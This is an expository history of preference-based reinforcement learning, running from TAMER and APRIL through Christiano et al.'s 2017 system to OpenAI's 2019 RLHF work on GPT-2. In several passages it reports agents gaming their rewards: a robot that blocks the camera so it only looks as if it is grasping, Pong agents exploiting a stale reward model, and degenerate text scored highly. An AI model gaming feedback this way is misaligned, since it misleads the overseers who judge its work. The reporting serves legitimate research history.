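Suppose that in some Tetris position, the model predicts a trainer response of 0.2 for placing a piece on the left and 0.1 for placing it on the right. The agent places it on the left, and the trainer responds with −1. The error is −1.2, so the agent lowers its prediction for that choice in similar positions. Once the prediction falls below 0.1, the agent tries the right side. A good trainer can therefore get the agent to explore without a separate exploration mechanism.

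An ordinary reinforcement learner adds up rewards far into the future and has to determine which earlier actions led to them. Knox and Stone thought this was unnecessary with an attentive trainer, who has already considered an action's long-term effects and responds within seconds. Their agent therefore maximizes only the trainer's next predicted signal. This makes learning much simpler, but the trainer has to watch closely and know which actions will help later.

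TAMER uses ratings of single actions, not comparisons. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so the same move might earn praise early on and nothing later. Asking trainers which of two behaviours is better largely avoids this problem, because they judge both by the same standard.

Knox and Stone (2008) reported in *TAMER* that, in the first tests, the agent learned to clear an average of more than 50 lines of Tetris by its third game, about ten times faster than the best programs that learned without a trainer. For the 2009 experiments, they planned about 10 minutes of practice and a session of about 15 minutes, and their trainers included people from outside computer science. Learning this quickly from so little human effort is impressive, but programs that learned from the game's own score could eventually clear thousands of lines.

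Stone and other researchers later adapted the method to much richer inputs in *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017). They posted the paper in September 2017, three months after Christiano and colleagues' paper. A group with roots outside the alignment community was therefore working in a similar direction at about the same time, although it could have read the earlier paper by then.

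### Ranking actions

Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz and two colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt and Marburg University approached the problem through preference learning, a branch of machine learning concerned with predicting rankings. They introduced their method in *Preference-Based Policy Iteration* (2011) and gave a fuller account a year later.

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues objected that reinforcement learning requires numerical rewards even where any number would be arbitrary. In an earlier simulation of cancer treatment, for instance, researchers had set the reward for a patient's death at −60. The longer paper, *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012), also gives the example of annotated chess games. Commentators mark moves as good or as blunders, and positions as better for one side, but they don't say how much better.

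The method improves a policy in rounds:

1. Pick a sample of states.
2. In each state, try two actions several times, following the current policy after each one, and see how things turn out.
3. If one action does clearly better, record that it beats the other in that state.
4. Train a model on these records to rank the actions in any state, and use its top choice as the new policy.

The model contains a small classifier for every pair of actions, and the classifiers vote. Four actions need six classifiers.

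An existing method, approximate policy iteration, also tried out actions in this way, but it learned from a state only if one action clearly beat all the others. This wastes information when there are many similar actions. Fürnkranz and colleagues compared the methods on two standard problems. In one, an agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. In the other, mountain car, a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The table gives the share of sampled states from which each method could learn.

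| Task | Number of actions | Approximate policy iteration | Preference-based version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 3 | 59% | 74% |
| Pole balancing | 9 | 27% | 78% |
| Mountain car | 3 | 32% | 45% |
| Mountain car | 9 | 15% | 54% |

With more actions, the preference-based method also found a good policy much more often than the older method. The experiment shows that learning from comparisons uses data efficiently. It doesn't show that comparisons can replace numerical rewards, because the programs still used those rewards to decide which action had done better.

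The team's second experiment used no numerical reward. The agent chose among four doses each month in a simulated six-month course of chemotherapy, where a higher dose shrinks the tumour but is more toxic. A treatment that the patient survived counted as better than one that killed the patient. If the patient survived both, one treatment was better only if it was at least as good on both toxicity and final tumour size. Otherwise the two were incomparable, and the agent learned nothing from the pair.

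After training on 1,000 simulated patients, the learned policy had a lower death rate on 200 new ones than random dosing or any of the four fixed doses. No random mixture of the fixed doses beat it on both toxicity and tumour size. The method has an advantage over a numerical reward, because nobody had to decide how much toxicity to accept for a smaller tumour. But the preferences came from a program that applied the rule to simulated outcomes, not from doctors judging treatments.

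### Ranking whole behaviours

Riad Akrour, Marc Schoenauer and Michèle Sebag worked on robot swarms at a French laboratory shared by INRIA, CNRS and Université Paris-Sud. The designer of a swarm knows what the group should achieve but not what to reward each robot for, and can't easily demonstrate the behaviour. Accurate simulators are also hard to build. But the designer can still watch the robots and say whether they are improving.

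*Preference-Based Policy Learning* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2011) turned this into a loop. The robot demonstrates a behaviour and the expert ranks it against earlier ones. The robot uses the rankings to learn a function that scores behaviour, then looks for a new policy with a high score and demonstrates that. This loop contains the core of RLHF as defined above, six years before the paper by Christiano and colleagues.

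A policy has two descriptions: the weights of the neural network that runs the robot, and a summary of the robot's behaviour. The network's weights are a poor basis for predicting what the expert will like, because a tiny change in them can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle. To score behaviour, the robot therefore groups its sensor and motor readings into clusters and records the share of time it spent in each. These shares form a short list of numbers u that add up to 1, and the behaviour's score is w · u, where w is a separate list of learned weights.

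The robot chooses the weights by minimizing

½‖w‖² + C × (total shortfall)

where each comparison should satisfy w · u_better − w · u_worse ≥ 1. The shortfall is the amount by which a comparison misses this margin, and C sets how much that matters.

For example, let the three numbers in u be the shares of time a robot spends driving freely, turning and touching a wall. Behaviour A is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), behaviour B is (0.3, 0.2, 0.5), and the expert prefers A. The smallest weights that give a margin of 1 are (1.25, 0, −1.25), which reward free driving and penalise touching walls. They score A at 0.75 and B at −0.25. A new behaviour of (0.9, 0.1, 0) scores 1.125, so the robot predicts that the expert will prefer it to A.

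A robot that always shows the behaviour with the highest predicted score may never try anything new, since a situation it has never been in has a weight of zero. In 2011 Akrour and colleagues added a bonus for behaviour unlike what the expert had already seen. A year later, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, adopted a more principled rule from research on recommendation systems. The robot considers all the weights that fit the expert's answers so far and looks for the behaviour with the highest value of

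average over those weights of max(w · u_new, w · u_best)

where u_best is the best behaviour so far. Suppose that two sets of weights are equally plausible and the best behaviour scores 5 under both. A cautious variation scores 5.5 under both. A bold one scores 8 under the first set and 0 under the second, which averages only 4. But if the expert dislikes the bold behaviour, the robot can go back to the old one. Showing it is therefore worth (8 + 5)/2 = 6.5, compared with 5.5 for the cautious variation, and the robot should show the bold one.

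APRIL approximates this rule because calculating the exact average takes too much computation. Akrour and colleagues tested it on mountain car and on a 12-month version of the cancer simulation, using neural networks with 37 and 397 weights. On both problems, APRIL caught up with inverse reinforcement learning after 15 comparisons. Inverse reinforcement learning needed seven rounds on mountain car and two on the cancer problem, but it started with a full demonstration from an expert, while APRIL received a single yes or no after each attempt.

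A program again simulated the expert, for example by preferring the treatment with the lowest combined tumour size and toxicity. The test problems for the 2011 method were a robot in a maze and a pair of interacting robots. *On-board Robot Interactive Training* (2013), by the same three researchers, studied an e-puck, a small physical robot that learned directly from a human expert's preferences.

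### Comparing short clips

In *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012), Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli of Oregon State University showed an expert two short runs from the same starting state and asked which was closer to the desired behaviour. They thought people would find such pairs easier to judge than whole solutions. Christiano and colleagues also used pairs of short clips in 2017.

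The method assumes that the expert has a target policy in mind. Let d_A and d_B be the average distances between each clip and what the target policy would have done from the same start. The probability that the expert prefers clip A is

Φ((d_B − d_A)/σ)

If clip A is 1 away from the target, clip B is 2 away and σ is 1, the expert picks A 84% of the time. This is essentially Thurstone's model, with closeness to the target as the score. It allows for mistakes, which are most likely when the clips are about equally good.

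The agent uses Bayes' rule to infer the target policy from the answers. It begins with a broad range of possible policies, and each answer makes the policies that predicted it more plausible. It then draws a large sample of plausible policies and uses the best one. Unlike Akrour's group, Wilson and colleagues learned the policy without a separate function to score behaviour.

They also tried two ways of choosing questions. In the simpler one, the agent draws two plausible policies and asks about a state where they would behave very differently. In the other, the agent considers many possible questions and asks the one whose answer should change its beliefs most, which takes about ten times as much computation.

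They tested the method on four simulated tasks: mountain car, pole balancing, riding a bicycle and swinging a two-part robot up into a handstand. On mountain car, 50 questions chosen by the slower method were as useful as more than 500 random ones. Random questions often showed two clips that were hard to tell apart. Careful selection made little difference on the bicycle, however, and 25 random questions were enough for the handstand.

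The expert was again a program. It compared each clip with the behaviour of a hand-designed target policy, which was close to how the agent modelled the expert. This made the test easier than learning from a person, who might judge clips differently or have no complete policy in mind.

### A field with its own name

By 2013 this research was called preference-based reinforcement learning, and Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013) published a preliminary survey under that title at a European workshop on learning from feedback other than numerical rewards. Their full 2017 survey, written with Akrour and Gerhard Neumann, sorts the methods partly by what the expert compares.

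| The expert compares | Demand on the expert | What the algorithm must work out |
|---|---|---|
| Two actions in one state | High, because the expert must foresee their long-term results | Little beyond how to generalize to other states |
| Two states | Somewhat lower, but the expert must still look ahead | Which actions lead to the better states |
| Two trajectories | Lowest, because the expert can see the outcome | Which steps made one trajectory better |

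Wirth and colleagues also distinguish methods by what they learn. Wilson's group learned a policy, Fürnkranz's group learned a model that predicts which action is better, and Akrour's group learned what the survey calls a utility function, a numerical score for behaviour.

A utility function can score a whole trajectory or each step in it. If the trajectory's score is the sum of its steps' scores, an algorithm can learn step scores from comparisons of whole trajectories, and any standard reinforcement learning method can then use them as rewards. In 2016 Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann did this with a method that did not need to know in advance how actions change the world. Their method learns a reward from comparisons and then applies reinforcement learning to it, which makes it an even closer precursor of RLHF than the 2011 work. They also used the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry formula,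 mixed with a stricter rule. Most earlier methods in the survey used other formulas, often the margin rule that Akrour's group had adopted.

Some researchers used data from people. Andras Kupcsik and colleagues taught a robot arm to hand a bottle to someone who was sitting, walking or running. The recipient compared the robot's attempts and could also rate them from 1 to 10. Ashesh Jain and colleagues had users re-rank a robot's planned movements on 35 simulated tasks, such as carrying a knife near a person. Wirth and Fürnkranz extracted 2.12 million preferences from annotated chess games and came close to matching a near-optimal hand-written evaluation function. In 2012, Hiroaki Sugiyama and colleagues derived preferences from people's numerical ratings and applied them to dialogue, well before feedback became common in translation and summarization.

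Nearly all the other methods in the survey learned to solve simple control problems, using preferences that a program derived from a known reward. They typically needed only 5 to 40 comparisons, but researchers had usually chosen a few features that described the problem well, leaving little to learn. These small numbers are therefore a poor guide to harder tasks. The chess program had only 15 features and still needed millions of preferences for its best results. Methods that searched directly for a policy were generally practical only with fewer than about a hundred parameters.

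Wirth and colleagues acknowledged several limits of these methods. Few could learn a score that was not a weighted sum of features, and those that could became slow on large problems. The methods could not compare trajectories that began in different states or guarantee that an agent would avoid rare disasters, such as damaging the robot. Nobody could say which method was best, because each group used its own version of the test problems.

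The survey recommends borrowing from deep reinforcement learning, which trains large neural networks directly on raw inputs such as camera images. Wirth and colleagues submitted the survey in December 2016, but their November 2017 revision already discusses the results of Christiano and colleagues. The final text therefore can't show that Wirth and colleagues, or the field more broadly, were about to scale up independently of that work.

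### What motivated these researchers

Judged by their stated motives, none of these groups belonged to the alignment community. Knox and Stone wanted agents to learn from ordinary people and make fewer serious mistakes while learning, for example, to drive. Robohub's short profile *Brad Knox* compares this research to animal training and mentions that Knox tried the techniques on a pet dog. Akrour and colleagues wanted to program robots without a simulator or a hand-written reward, and a European project on robot swarms paid for part of their work. Wilson and colleagues, funded by the US Office of Naval Research, wanted an easier way to specify behaviour for complex robots and simulated agents. Wirth and colleagues hoped to make reinforcement learning usable by non-scientists.

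These aims overlap with alignment, since all the researchers wanted machines to do what a person had in mind. They presented this as a practical problem with the machines of the time, not as preparation for much more capable ones. The two communities had some contact by the end of this period. Wirth and colleagues list reward hacking first among their reasons for using preferences. In reward hacking, an agent earns its reward without doing the intended task, as when a robot vacuum cleaner covers up dirt so its camera can't see it. Wirth and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Christiano, Olah and others. The main methods were already at least four years old by then, so the safety argument was an added reason to continue the work, not the reason it began.

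## What was new in the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences?

The preference-based methods of the early 2010s worked on small problems, usually with a few hand-chosen features. In June 2017, Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried the same idea on video games and on simulated robots with many joints. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, they wrote that others had already considered learning a reward from human feedback and then optimizing it. They described their key contribution as scaling this up to deep reinforcement learning.

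The main obstacle was the amount of human time needed. The paper's Atari agents trained for 50 million steps, and at 15 steps a second a person would need more than 900 hours just to watch them. A reward model avoids this because it can learn from a few thousand human comparisons and then score all the other steps.

### Three processes at once

The system runs three processes in parallel, and none waits for the others to finish:

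1. The agent acts in its environment, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system selects pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, calls a tie or answers "can't tell".
3. The reward model, a neural network, adjusts its weights to fit the comparisons collected so far.

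The reward model assigns a number to each step, and a clip's score is the sum of its steps' numbers. The Bradley–Terry formula then converts the scores of two clips into the probability that a person prefers the first to the second.

Training minimizes the cross-entropy between these predictions and the answers. For one pair this is

−[μ_A ln P(A) + μ_B ln P(B)]

where μ is 1 for the chosen clip and 0 for the other, or ½ for each in a tie. The system throws away pairs that the person could not judge.

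An Atari clip has 25 steps. If the model predicts an average reward of 0.12 per step for clip A and 0.08 for clip B, the clips score 3 and 2, and the predicted probability that a person will choose A is 73%, as in the earlier example. If the person chooses A, training raises the predicted reward of every step in A and lowers that of every step in B. One comparison isn't enough to identify which moment made the difference. But over thousands of comparisons, shots that hit an enemy ship will appear mostly in the clips people chose, so the model learns to predict a high reward for them.

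People also make careless mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers are random. The prediction of 73% then becomes

0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71

or 71%. The correction is small here but matters when one clip is far better. If A's score is 10 higher than B's, the plain formula treats a choice of B as almost impossible, and one slip of the finger adds about 10 to the loss. With the correction, the model never gives either answer less than a 5% chance, so a single answer can't add more than −ln 0.05, or about 3.

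The team trained an ensemble of three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons, put their outputs on the same scale and averaged them. They also used the ensemble to choose which pairs of clips to ask people about. The system drew ten times as many pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three models' predictions differed most. If the models give one clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, a person's answer will show which of them is wrong. A pair is less likely to be selected if all three predict 50%.

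The predicted rewards change while the agent is learning from them, so the team chose reinforcement learning algorithms that handle such changes well. For the robots they used trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which limits how much each update can change the policy. For Atari they used advantage actor-critic (A2C), which makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than a second network had predicted.

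The researchers also removed hints that could have revealed the task. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and let a robot's run continue after it fell over, because ending it early would have given the agent information about the goal.

### Robots, games and a backflip

The first experiments used tasks with a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent and used to measure its success. They compared feedback from people with synthetic feedback, in which a program always picks the clip with the higher true reward.

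On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents that learned from 700 comparisons did nearly as well as agents that received the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as useful as synthetic ones to equally useful, except on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, where they were clearly more useful. This was apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The results are encouraging, but each human-feedback curve comes from a single run, and one author gave the feedback on two of the tasks.

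Agents trained with 1,400 synthetic comparisons did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, although the comparisons contain no information that the reward lacks. Christiano and colleagues suggested that learning is easier because the reward model also gives credit for behaviour that usually comes just before a reward. A referee for NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, found this explanation unsatisfying and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

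The seven Atari games were harder, and the team used 5,500 human comparisons for each. The table compares agents that learned from synthetic feedback with agents that learned from the game's own score.

| Game | Result with synthetic feedback |
|---|---|
| Pong, BeamRider | Matched or came close, with 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest, Q*bert | Came close eventually, but learned more slowly |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Improved a lot but never caught up |
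| Enduro | Struggled, as did the agent that learned from the score |

Human feedback usually worked as well as synthetic feedback or slightly worse, and often about as well as synthetic feedback with 40% fewer comparisons. In Q*bert, the agent trained by people never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that explores at random rarely overtakes another car. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, so their agent beat the one that learned from the score. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), described the failures more bluntly, listing Q*bert and Breakout as games in which the system did not work at all.

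The team then taught three behaviours for which no reward existed. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with other cars from about 1,300. OpenAI reported in *Learning from human preferences* (2017) that writing a reward function for the backflip by hand took two hours and produced a less elegant flip.

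The backflip best shows why someone would want this method, because a person can recognize a good flip immediately but will struggle to define one in terms of joint angles and speeds. The evidence for the backflip is a set of videos, not a measurement. Leike and colleagues cited it as something a non-expert could teach the system, but the 2017 paper states that its authors gave the feedback for all three new behaviours.

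### What happened when the feedback stopped

The researchers removed or changed parts of the system one at a time, using synthetic feedback, to find out which parts mattered. Agents did particularly badly when the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, some of these agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so they played endless rallies.

The cause is distribution shift. Early clips show a clumsy agent, so a reward model trained only on those clips can be wrong about the situations a better agent gets into. It scores some of them too highly, and the agent learns to seek them out because it is trained to maximise the score. If people keep comparing clips, they see the strange behaviour and rate it lower. Akrour's group had also collected feedback throughout training, but the experiment showed how badly things can go without it when the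 reward model is a neural network.

Other changes had mixed effects:

- **Choice of questions.** Asking about the pairs on which the ensemble disagreed was worse than asking about random pairs on some tasks.
- **Scores instead of comparisons.** On the robotics tasks, a reward model that learned from comparisons worked much better than one that learned from clips' true total rewards. On Atari, neither was consistently better.
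- **Single frames instead of clips.** On the robotics tasks, the system would have needed many more comparisons of single frames to do as well.

Continued feedback does not help if the behaviour fools the person. OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge depth. The lines worked for one robot and one camera angle, but they don't provide a general way to notice when an agent has learned to look successful without doing the task.

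### What the authors took from earlier work

Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm follows "the same basic approach" as two papers by Akrour's group, APRIL and a successor from 2014. They also wrote that their way of asking for feedback closely follows that of Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli.

*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), the later of the two papers, kept APRIL's loop and added a model of the user's mistakes. In this model, people err only when two behaviours are close in value. If the better one leads by z, and z is less than a threshold δ, the user picks it with probability (δ + z)/(2δ). If δ = 2, the user is right 75% of the time when the lead is 1, and always right when it is more than 2. Since δ is unknown, the program averages over a range of values. The 2017 paper's 10% rule also allows for mistakes on easy comparisons.

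Akrour and colleagues had also seen the trade-off between long and short demonstrations. APRIL's expert had to watch long ones, which made ranking errors more likely. Wilson's group used short clips, but needed to know in advance which starting states were worth looking at. Christiano and colleagues combined a learned reward with short clips, and took the clips from wherever the agent was. The two clips being compared therefore usually start from different situations, which Wirth and colleagues' survey had listed as a case existing methods could not handle. Christiano and colleagues instructed people to judge only what happened in the clip and to ignore, for example, how many lives the player had left.

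| | Akrour and colleagues | Wilson and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people compare | Whole trajectories | Short clips from the same starting state | Clips of one to two seconds, usually from different states |
| What the system learns from the answers | A weighted sum of hand-coded features | A target policy built on hand-coded features | A neural network that scores each step |
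| How it finds a policy | Searches for behaviour worth showing | Picks the best of many plausible policies | Deep reinforcement learning |
| Who answered in the tests | Mostly a program | A program | Contractors, the authors and a program |

The tasks were also much harder. Akrour's group had worked on small discrete problems and on continuous ones with four degrees of freedom (independent ways to move). The 2017 robots had dozens, and the Atari agents learned from images of the screen. Christiano and colleagues gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time, because most answers took only three to five seconds.

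Christiano and colleagues give the closest precursor, the 2016 paper by Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, less space than it deserves, citing it in a list of ten without discussing it. A NIPS referee named that paper when objecting that the new method was not different enough from existing work. Another referee called the method a trivial extension of earlier ones. The third recommended acceptance and predicted that the new paper would get a lot of attention.

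The basic idea was old, as the sceptical referees said, but making it work was not trivial. Jan Leike, the paper's second author, later wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that he had thought the method reasonably likely to fail. Deep reinforcement learning was unstable even with a fixed reward, and here the reward changed during training. According to Leike, the Atari results depended on Dario Amodei's intuitions about tuning. Leike has an interest in the paper's reputation, but the experiments support his account, since small changes to the set-up could spoil the results.

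Akrour gave a more measured view in the slides for a 2024 talk, *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*. He described the 2017 system as one of the first to combine preferences with deep reinforcement learning, and noted its large study with non-expert users. He also listed what the system gave up to reach that scale. It could choose only among things the agent had already done, whereas APRIL looked for new behaviour that would be informative to show the expert. He added that the system's ensemble of three networks may be a poor measure of the reward model's uncertainty.

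The two groups had different users in mind. Christiano and colleagues calculated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, so they saw little to gain from reducing the number of comparisons further. Akrour, who now wants to help farmers decide when to water and fertilize their crops, considers 500 or more comparisons unrealistic. A company can hire contractors to answer thousands of questions, but a farmer who wants a personal system has to answer them alone. For a user like that, the older methods were ahead because they needed only 5 to 40 comparisons, although they managed this only on simple problems.

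### Did concern about advanced AI shape the design?

The paper's introduction connects the problem of writing rewards to concerns about AI systems whose objectives differ from ours. It cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an article by Stuart Russell on whether to fear very intelligent robots, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and Christiano had co-written. Most of the rest could have come from any reinforcement learning group. The announcements put safety first, with OpenAI presenting the work as a step towards safe AI and typical of its safety team's work, and Leike and colleagues introducing it as a product of DeepMind's technical safety team.

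A company might describe its research this way to look responsible, so Christiano's earlier writing is better evidence. He had been writing about the subject since 2015, before he joined OpenAI full-time. In *Efficient feedback*, a post on Arbital, he argued that the safest ways to train AI would need a lot of human judgment, and that the cost of this judgment was already holding back research on controlling AI. The post proposed training an "evaluator" to predict people's ratings while the main system learned from the evaluator. It suggested that people could compare results instead of scoring them, since they may want to raise their standards as the system improves, and recommended asking them about the most informative cases.

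The 2017 system has all of these features, so the motive influenced what Christiano chose to build. But none of the features required that motive. Knox and Stone had noticed the problem of rising standards while studying how people train game-playing agents, and Akrour's group had looked for informative questions to save a robot designer's time. The post discusses standard research on active learning but does not mention preference-based reinforcement learning, so Christiano may have reached part of the idea independently and found the precursors later, as Merton would have expected.

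At least one design choice went against Christiano's earlier safety thinking. Christiano had proposed "approval-directed" agents, which take whichever action they expect a human overseer to rate most highly, and had argued that they would fail less dangerously than agents that pursue a goal. TAMER's agent is close to this, since it picks the action with the highest predicted signal from its trainer. The 2017 agent instead tries to maximise the sum of predicted rewards over time, as an ordinary reinforcement learner does.

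The motive had a clearer effect on the experiment's purpose. Christiano later recalled that many researchers, including some in alignment, had thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgments. More ambitious safety proposals also relied on such training, so there was little point in pursuing them until someone showed that it worked. Christiano had considered using only synthetic feedback, but Amodei argued that real people would make the result more convincing. Amodei expressed a similar view in public. Axios' *Google and Musk move to prevent AI apocalypse* (December 2017) quoted Amodei as saying that people worried about the future should study "the relatively mundane things that go wrong in AI systems today".

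The 2017 paper's stated motive was therefore alignment. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), which Leike led at DeepMind, then made learned rewards the basis of a research programme for getting agents to act on their users' intentions.

### Who else was close?

Christiano and colleagues described their work as part of a recent trend toward scaling up this kind of learning, and cited examples from 2016 and 2017. Chelsea Finn and colleagues had used neural networks for inverse reinforcement learning, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon had used them to imitate experts, and other teams had used demonstrations to give deep reinforcement learning a head start. All of these researchers wanted to train large networks without relying only on a hand-written reward. But their methods learned mainly from demonstrations, which don't help with behavior that nobody can demonstrate, such as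 the backflip in Christiano's experiments.

The most similar work was Deep TAMER, which Warnell and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin posted three months later. As in the original TAMER, a person sends signals while the agent plays; here the game is Atari bowling. The system applies each signal to what the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier, to allow for the person's reaction time. It first trains an autoencoder on images of the game and reuses the encoder, so that it doesn't have to learn to interpret the screen from the person's few signals.

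After 15 minutes of feedback, the agents played better than people, often including their own trainers. Several earlier deep reinforcement learning systems had scored 35 to 70 points out of 270 after days of training. Warnell and colleagues pointed out that their method needed only a few thousand steps and an ordinary laptop, while Christiano's method needed about 10 million steps in a simulator that had to run during training. This is an advantage for a physical robot, but Warnell and colleagues tested only one game, and their agent considered only the next signal from its trainer.

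Deep TAMER is good evidence that deep networks would soon have learned from human feedback without the alignment community. It cites the 2017 paper, but its method comes from TAMER and takes little from Christiano's. It is weaker evidence that someone else would have built the same system, with comparisons, a separate reward model and reinforcement learning on top. The researchers best placed to do that were Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann, who had all three parts in 2016 and recommended deep reinforcement learning in their survey. When the OpenAI and DeepMind team published its system, they had not published one on that scale, and they lacked a laboratory's computing budget and contractors.

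## Who brought preference learning to language models?

When Christiano and colleagues published their system for games and robots in 2017, some language researchers, mostly in machine translation, were already training software on judgments of its output. A professional has to write a reference translation, which is slow and expensive, but any bilingual reader can quickly rate an existing one. OpenAI's safety researchers turned to text later, with much larger models, and their work led to ChatGPT.

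### Translation systems that learned from ratings

In *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation*, Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy (2016) tuned a translation system without showing it any correct translations. For each sentence, the system produced one translation and received one score. Researchers call this bandit feedback because a gambler who pulls the lever of one slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", doesn't learn what the others would have paid. Sokolov and colleagues simulated the user's scores with BLEU, a standard measure of how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference.

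Later that year, Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues (2016) tested learning from comparisons in *Stochastic Structured Prediction under Bandit Feedback*. The system picks one translation that it rates highly and one that it rates poorly, and a simulated user indicates whether they are in the wrong order. If they are, the system adjusts its weights to make that ordering less likely. This method learned faster than two methods based on scores, both in translation and in marking noun phrases. It had no reward model, so every training step needed a new judgment.

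Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber applied the idea to neural networks in *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (July 2017), a month after Christiano's paper. They did not cite Christiano, but their abstract contains the phrase "reinforcement learning from human feedback", and they used A2C, the algorithm that Christiano's team had used for Atari. Their simulated raters were more realistic than earlier ones because the team studied how much real people disagree about translations and added that much noise to the BLEU scores. The team also tested raters who were too harsh, too generous, or able to give only a thumbs up or down.

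With perfect feedback, the German–English system's average translation score rose 2.8 points from 38.3, and the Chinese–English system's rose 1.1 points from 32.8. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback still produced a gain of at least a point, and human levels of noise reduced the gain by about 30%. But the systems had already seen over 95% of these sentences in earlier training. On new text, learning from scores worked better than further training on correct translations for the German–English system, but not for the Chinese–English one.

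Real users' ratings were harder to learn from. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) used about 148,000 ratings that eBay customers had given to translated product titles on a five-star scale. The ratings were too unreliable to improve the translation system much. Signals from how people used the site's search engine worked better.

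A month later, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) reported an experiment with more careful raters. Sixteen university students rated 800 translations from German on a five-point scale, and 14 compared the same translations in pairs. The researchers then trained small neural networks to predict these judgments, using the Bradley–Terry formula for the comparisons. They used the predictions as rewards, which saved human time, as in Christiano's system. The best version, which learned from the ratings, improved translation by more than one BLEU point.

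This system has all three parts of RLHF, and it appeared 16 months before OpenAI's first paper on using RLHF for language. Kreutzer and colleagues cite both Knox and Stone and Christiano's team, so they knew of the team's 2017 system. But Kreutzer and Riezler's group at Heidelberg had been training translation systems on simulated feedback before that system existed.

### OpenAI moves to text

Christiano hoped to apply the method to language by the first half of 2018. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a January 2023 forum post, he recalled that a prototype built in mid-2017 on an older kind of language model had not looked promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI in 2017, started a larger team in 2018, and it finished its first project in 2019.

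Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) described that project in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The team started with a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (learned numbers). People read the beginning of a text and picked the best of four continuations. The reward model was a copy of the language model with a new last layer that produced a single score. The team then trained the language model to raise this score using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small.

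The most important addition was a penalty for drifting from the original model. If r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training and ρ is the original model, the reward becomes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x)/ρ(y|x))

Suppose β is 0.5 and an answer with a score of 3 has become 100 times as likely as it was in the original model. The penalty is 0.5 × ln 100 ≈ 2.3, which leaves a reward of 0.7. An answer with a score of 2 whose probability has not changed has no penalty, so its reward is 2. An answer that the original model would almost never have written therefore needs a much higher score for the new model to learn to write it.

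Without the penalty, the model filled its continuations with strings such as "easily easily easily", which the reward model scored highly. Once, a programming error reversed the reward while the penalty still kept the language natural. Because the team had told raters to mark sexually explicit text as very bad, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text. The team was asleep during training and discovered the problem after waking up.

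The penalty is the part of the recipe that most distinguishes it from the 2017 system. Ziegler and colleagues took it from Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to generate music in 2017 and to train chatbots in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019).

After training on 5,000 human choices, the new model wrote continuations that raters preferred to the original's 88% of the time when the aim was cheerful text and 86% when it was vivid description. Summarization went less well, even with 60,000 choices. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, which was not what the researchers wanted. Raters preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, but they liked the first three sentences of the post even more. The researchers suspected that some raters checked for copying as a quick way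 to confirm that a summary was accurate.

The team had first asked raters for marks out of ten, but the raters' standards drifted as the model changed. The students in Heidelberg had managed well with marks, perhaps because they were judging a fixed set of translations rather than a system that kept improving.

### Summaries in Darmstadt

Earlier that month, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) published a similar method in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. They worked mainly at the Technical University of Darmstadt, where Fürnkranz had studied preference-based reinforcement learning. They criticized ROUGE, a counterpart of BLEU that researchers commonly used as the reward for summarizers. They showed that more than half of the summaries with good ROUGE scores were not good according to human ratings.

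They reused ratings that crowd workers had given to 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. They converted these ratings into preferences between pairs of summaries, then used the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a small network on top of BERT. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.51, compared with 0.29 for a common version of ROUGE.

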